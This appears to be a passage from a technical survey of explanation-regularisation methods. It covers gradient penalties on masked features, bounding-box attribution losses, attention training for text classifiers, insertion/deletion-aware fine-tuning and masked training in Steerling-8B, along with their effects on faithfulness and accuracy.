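with $v = 0.6$, $w = 1$ and $b = 1$. At the full input the unit is on, and the gradient for feature 1 is $0.6 - vw$, or zero. Lowering $v$ or $w$ raises this gradient, so training has a direction to move in. Changing the threshold $b$ has no effect until $b$ passes 2, when the unit switches off and the gradient jumps to 0.6. This resembles the flat stretches and jumps of the deletion score, but here they affect only the thresholds, and gradient descent can still use the other weights. A smooth substitute for the ReLU would remove the jumps. If the developer explains a probability instead of a logit, the curved final step generally gives the thresholds some influence too, but still no warning that a unit is about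 to switch.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used a gradient penalty to correct a model's reasons as well as its answers. For each training example $n$, an expert supplies a mask with $A_{nd} = 1$ wherever feature $d$ should not matter. If $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2.$$

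The penalty shrinks gradients on the forbidden features but isn't designed to enlarge them elsewhere. Ross and colleagues point out that even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient when an example is far from the decision boundary, and that nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

The penalty uses log-probabilities because these worked best in practice, and the formula suggests one reason. With two classes, the derivative inside the brackets equals $1-2p$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits, where $p$ is the probability of the first class. Unlike the gradient of the probability itself, this derivative doesn't vanish when the model is very confident, so greater confidence alone doesn't remove the penalty. It does vanish when the model is undecided, at $p = 0.5$.

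Their main image experiment added a grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When trained with the penalty, using masks that marked the squares, it reached 96% test accuracy, the same as on ordinary digits. This is better evidence than an improved heatmap, because randomising the squares tests what the network relies on without using any attribution.

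The method needs an expert who knows about the shortcut and can mark it. It also needs a suitable $\lambda_1$, which can't be chosen using the usual validation data if they contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the two losses are about equal, since a much larger value reduces the network to random guessing.

"Right for the Right Reasons" also describes a method for cases where no masks are available. It trains one network, marks the features where that network's gradients are largest, and trains a second network with a penalty on those features. On the digits with grey squares, one round recovered ordinary accuracy. An expert would still have to decide which of the resulting networks relied on more appropriate features.

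### Boxes instead of outlines

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, applied the idea to photographs containing several kinds of object. They used bounding boxes, which take less work to draw than exact outlines. Their energy loss is the negative of the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box:

$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_i M_i\,\phi_i^{+}}{\sum_i \phi_i^{+}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = -\text{EPG}.$$

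$M_i$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside it, and $\phi_i^{+}$ is the attribution score with negative values set to zero. The energy loss doesn't require the attribution to fill the box. The L1 loss compares the attribution at every pixel with the mask, so it rewards high scores even on background inside the box. The L1 loss gave the best intersection over union, while the energy loss gave the largest share of positive attribution inside the box and more often highlighted the object itself.

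Training with boxes on 25 images, 1% of the PASCAL VOC 2007 training set, raised the share of attribution inside the box by up to 23.0 percentage points. With boxes on 10% of the images, the results were close to those with boxes on every image. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% made almost no difference to models trained with the energy loss. Rao and colleagues also saved computation by penalising attributions at a middle layer, so the extra backward pass could stop before the input. Training ran 1.7 times as fast, and the input-level attributions improved by a similar amount.

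These figures measure agreement with the boxes, which the training directly rewards. How much they show about the model depends partly on the attribution method. Some of the models were B-cos networks, whose design makes each output an exact sum of pixel contributions, so their attributions reflect the computation more closely than an ordinary heatmap does.

An experiment with birds tested reliance more directly. In the training pictures, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, but in the test pictures either kind could appear on either background. With boxes on 1% of the training pictures, the energy loss raised accuracy on water birds shown on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and accuracy on all the pictures from 68.7% to 71.2%. The model therefore depended less on the background, but 56.1% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so the background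 probably still misled it.

### When mainly the displayed explanation changes

For text classifiers, researchers often use the same kind of training to make attention match the words that people mark as relevant. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether this also changed attributions that the training did not target. They trained a language model on short film-review sentences and measured how well each attribution ranked the marked words above the others. They scored the rankings by area under the curve (AUC), where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

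Two of the checking methods, ALTI and DecompX, track how information from each word mixes as it passes through the layers. Attention rollout combines the attention weights from all layers, while the attention column in the table uses only those from the last layer.

| What training pushed towards the marked words | Attention | Attention rollout | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
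| Attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Attention, with a strict limit on disagreement | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Attention rollout, with the same kind of limit | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 |

Training attention raised its agreement with the marked words from 35.6 to 78.6, but DecompX's agreement rose only from 57.5 to 57.8. If the model had come to rely much more on those words, methods that trace the whole computation, such as DecompX, should have shown it too. Ferreira and colleagues also found that the rankings from the untargeted methods mostly did not change after training.

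Attention probably did poorly on the beer reviews because information mixes between words, and the same mixing could explain this result. The last layer can put its attention on "gorgeous" while the vector at that position carries evidence from elsewhere in the sentence. When measured layer by layer, agreement between the attention weights and the marked words improved only at the top. Sarpong and Commey note that deliberate manipulation can also produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing a prediction. Here, ordinary training towards human marks seems to have separated the displayed explanation from the computation without any intent to deceive.

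The evidence is indirect because it depends on the untargeted methods being reasonably faithful. ALTI's agreement did rise by 5.5 points, so what the model relies on may have changed a little. The experiments also cover only one pretrained model and one kind of task.

The last row of the table makes the interpretation more convincing. Attention rollout depends on every layer, so changing only the top layer can't satisfy a strict limit on it. When Ferreira and colleagues imposed that limit, DecompX's agreement rose to 81.3. The check can therefore detect a change throughout the model, which makes the lack of change in DecompX's agreement in the second row more informative.

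### Training on insertion and deletion

Training needs no human annotations if the explanation loss is itself an occlusion test. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2023) fine-tunes classifiers to improve the insertion and deletion scores of their LIME, Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM explanations.

To restore the missing gradient, they replace the selection of the top $s$ features with a soft mask:

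$$r_i = \sigma\big(T(\phi_i - t_s)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $t_s$ lies halfway between the attribution scores in places $s$ and $s+1$, and $T$ controls how sharp the mask is. For scores of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.19 and $s = 2$, the cut-off $t_s$ is 0.195. With the value of $T$ that their rule gives for these scores, the mask selects 88% of feature 1, 51% of feature 2 and 49% of feature 3. The insertion test blends the selected fractions into the baseline, and the deletion test blends them out of the image. This mask is simpler than AHA's soft ranking because it needs only a cut-off, not a matrix of features and places.

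If $x^{\text{ins}}_s$ and $x^{\text{del}}_s$ are the blended images, the two penalties are

$$\Omega_{\text{ins}} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log f(x^{\text{ins}}_s), \qquad \Omega_{\text{del}} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log\frac{f(x)}{f(x^{\text{del}}_s)}.$$

One loss term trains the model to recognise the correct class from the top-ranked features, and another trains it to give that class a lower probability when those features are missing. The full loss adds these terms to the usual classification loss, along with a small penalty that stops the attribution scores from growing without limit.

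On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained this way had better insertion and deletion scores than those fine-tuned normally or with two earlier explanation penalties. In a sample of 1,000 test images explained with Grad-CAM, the method improved both scores for 57.8% of images and worsened both for 6.9%, compared with 34.6% and 11.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also had the best scores on all six tabular data sets, but not in every Grad-CAM comparison on the image data set STL-10.

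This training adds considerable computation. For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, selecting up to half of the 1,024 pixels, 16 at a time, means that each training image needs 32 altered images for insertion and 32 for deletion at every update. Grad-CAM also uses a gradient, so training on it requires second derivatives. LIME doesn't require them, because it calculates its scores from the model's outputs by a fixed formula, but it needs 200 altered images for each explanation.

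A better score from this training is hard to interpret, because the model has changed as well as the attribution. Suppose training turns the three-feature model into one that ignores features 2 and 3 and scores 0.2 plus 0.7 if feature 1 is present. The full input still scores 0.9. On the old model, the ranking 1, 2, 3 had a deletion score of 0.467 and an insertion score of 0.833. On the new model, the same ranking has a deletion score of 0.2 and an insertion score of 0.9. The deletion score improved only because the model changed, since no ranking could have done better on the old model. Edin and colleagues introduced normalised scores for this kind of comparison between models.

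Yoshikawa and Iwata provide a partial check with a measure that their training doesn't optimise, a version of sensitivity-n that hides four random blocks of each image. The correlation it measures improved on both image collections, but this is also an occlusion test, and the model had been trained on incomplete images. The improvement may have come from the model depending on fewer features or combining them more simply. Either change would benefit users of the new model.

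### Making hidden inputs familiar

Some developers train a model on incomplete inputs without telling it which features should matter. The aim is to make occlusion tests valid for the model people will use, whereas the fine-tuned copies described earlier exist only for evaluation. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* did this during fine-tuning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does it from the start of training, using Steerling-8B, a model built by Guide Labs, where the researchers work.

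They define faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions, such as replacing a token with a mask. Agreement requires an attribution to predict the effect of each intervention within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$\big|\Delta_{\text{observed}} - \Delta_{\text{predicted}}\big| \le \xi.$$

Validity requires the interventions to be of a kind that the model met in training, which is meant to answer the out-of-distribution objection.

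Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore tokens that have been replaced with masks. The proportion masked during training varies from none to all. Its training therefore included masked text, unlike that of GPT-2 in Basu and Chakraborty's test. However, random masking may rarely produce the pattern left by removing the top-ranked tokens.

Training a model on masked inputs doesn't guarantee that its attributions match the effects of masking. Madsen and colleagues define a token's attribution as the fall in the output logit when that token alone is masked, so the two match by definition for single tokens. They can still differ for pairs, as they do for the duplicates in the three-feature model. Training that model on every possible mask wouldn't help if its outputs stayed the same.

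A model trained to fill gaps learns to infer a masked word from the words around it. This training may make it more common for hiding a word to have little effect on the model's output, because the model can recover the word from context. For example, hiding someone's age changes little if their year of birth is still visible.

Steerling-8B also explains its outputs in terms of topics, which the researchers call concepts, as well as input tokens. A layer just before the output splits the logit for a token $y$ into contributions from a library of over 33,000 named concepts and a remainder:

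$$\ell_y = \sum_{c}\phi_c(y) + \rho(y).$$

If "sports" contributes 2 to a logit of 5, removing that contribution lowers the logit by exactly 2. The attribution matches the effect of removal because the last step is a sum, whatever the earlier layers do. Madsen and colleagues therefore add further conditions, including that the names describe the concepts accurately and that the remainder $\rho$ is not too large. A variable named "sports" might also carry information about gender, which would make its name misleading even if its contribution were correct. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

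Their evidence comes from models whose training compute spanned three orders of magnitude. As compute increased, the models predicted concepts more accurately, relied less on the remainder, separated named concepts better from other information, and aligned those concepts more closely with their labels. These trends support the concept layer, but they don't show whether token scores predict the effect of masking several tokens. The results also come from a developer studying its own models, so independent tests would be valuable.

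### What the models give up in accuracy

Whether accuracy rises or falls depends largely on whether the features that training discourages are still useful when the model is deployed. In the experiments with grey squares and birds, those features misled the model at test time, so accuracy rose. In ordinary photographs, an object's surroundings often help to identify it, and Rao and colleagues found an overall trade-off between attribution inside the boxes and classification. With boxes on 25 images, the 23-point gain came with a fall of only 0.3 points in F1, the measure of classification. Some models improved on both.

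The results of the text experiments are less encouraging. The table shows F1 averaged over 15 training runs, on the film-review sentences used for development and on a separate set of longer reviews.

| What training pushed towards the marked words | Short sentences | Longer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.95 | 91.01 |
| Attention | 93.56 | 93.10 |
| Attention rollout, with a strict limit | 90.78 | 89.56 |

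Training attention improved classification of the longer reviews, though Ferreira and colleagues trace much of the gain to a drop in the number of runs that generalised badly. The training that clearly changed what the model relied on made classification worse on both sets. Higher accuracy on new text is therefore not evidence that a model has started to use the words people marked. People may also have left words that are useful for judging sentiment unmarked, so a model forced to depend on the marked words could lose legitimate evidence.

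When Yoshikawa and Iwata trained models on insertion and deletion, accuracy depended on how much of the image the penalties covered. When the penalties covered the top 50% of pixels, accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning or slightly lower. At 30%, accuracy on the image datasets fell further, which they attribute to forcing the model to classify from less than a third of each picture.

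Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison can't show how much interpretability reduces performance, because the models also differ in data and design. The experiments with and without the concept layer are more informative, and Madsen and colleagues report a small penalty that stays constant with scale. This penalty covers only the concept layer. Masked training also affects performance, and a developer would have to measure that effect against a model trained to predict the next token.
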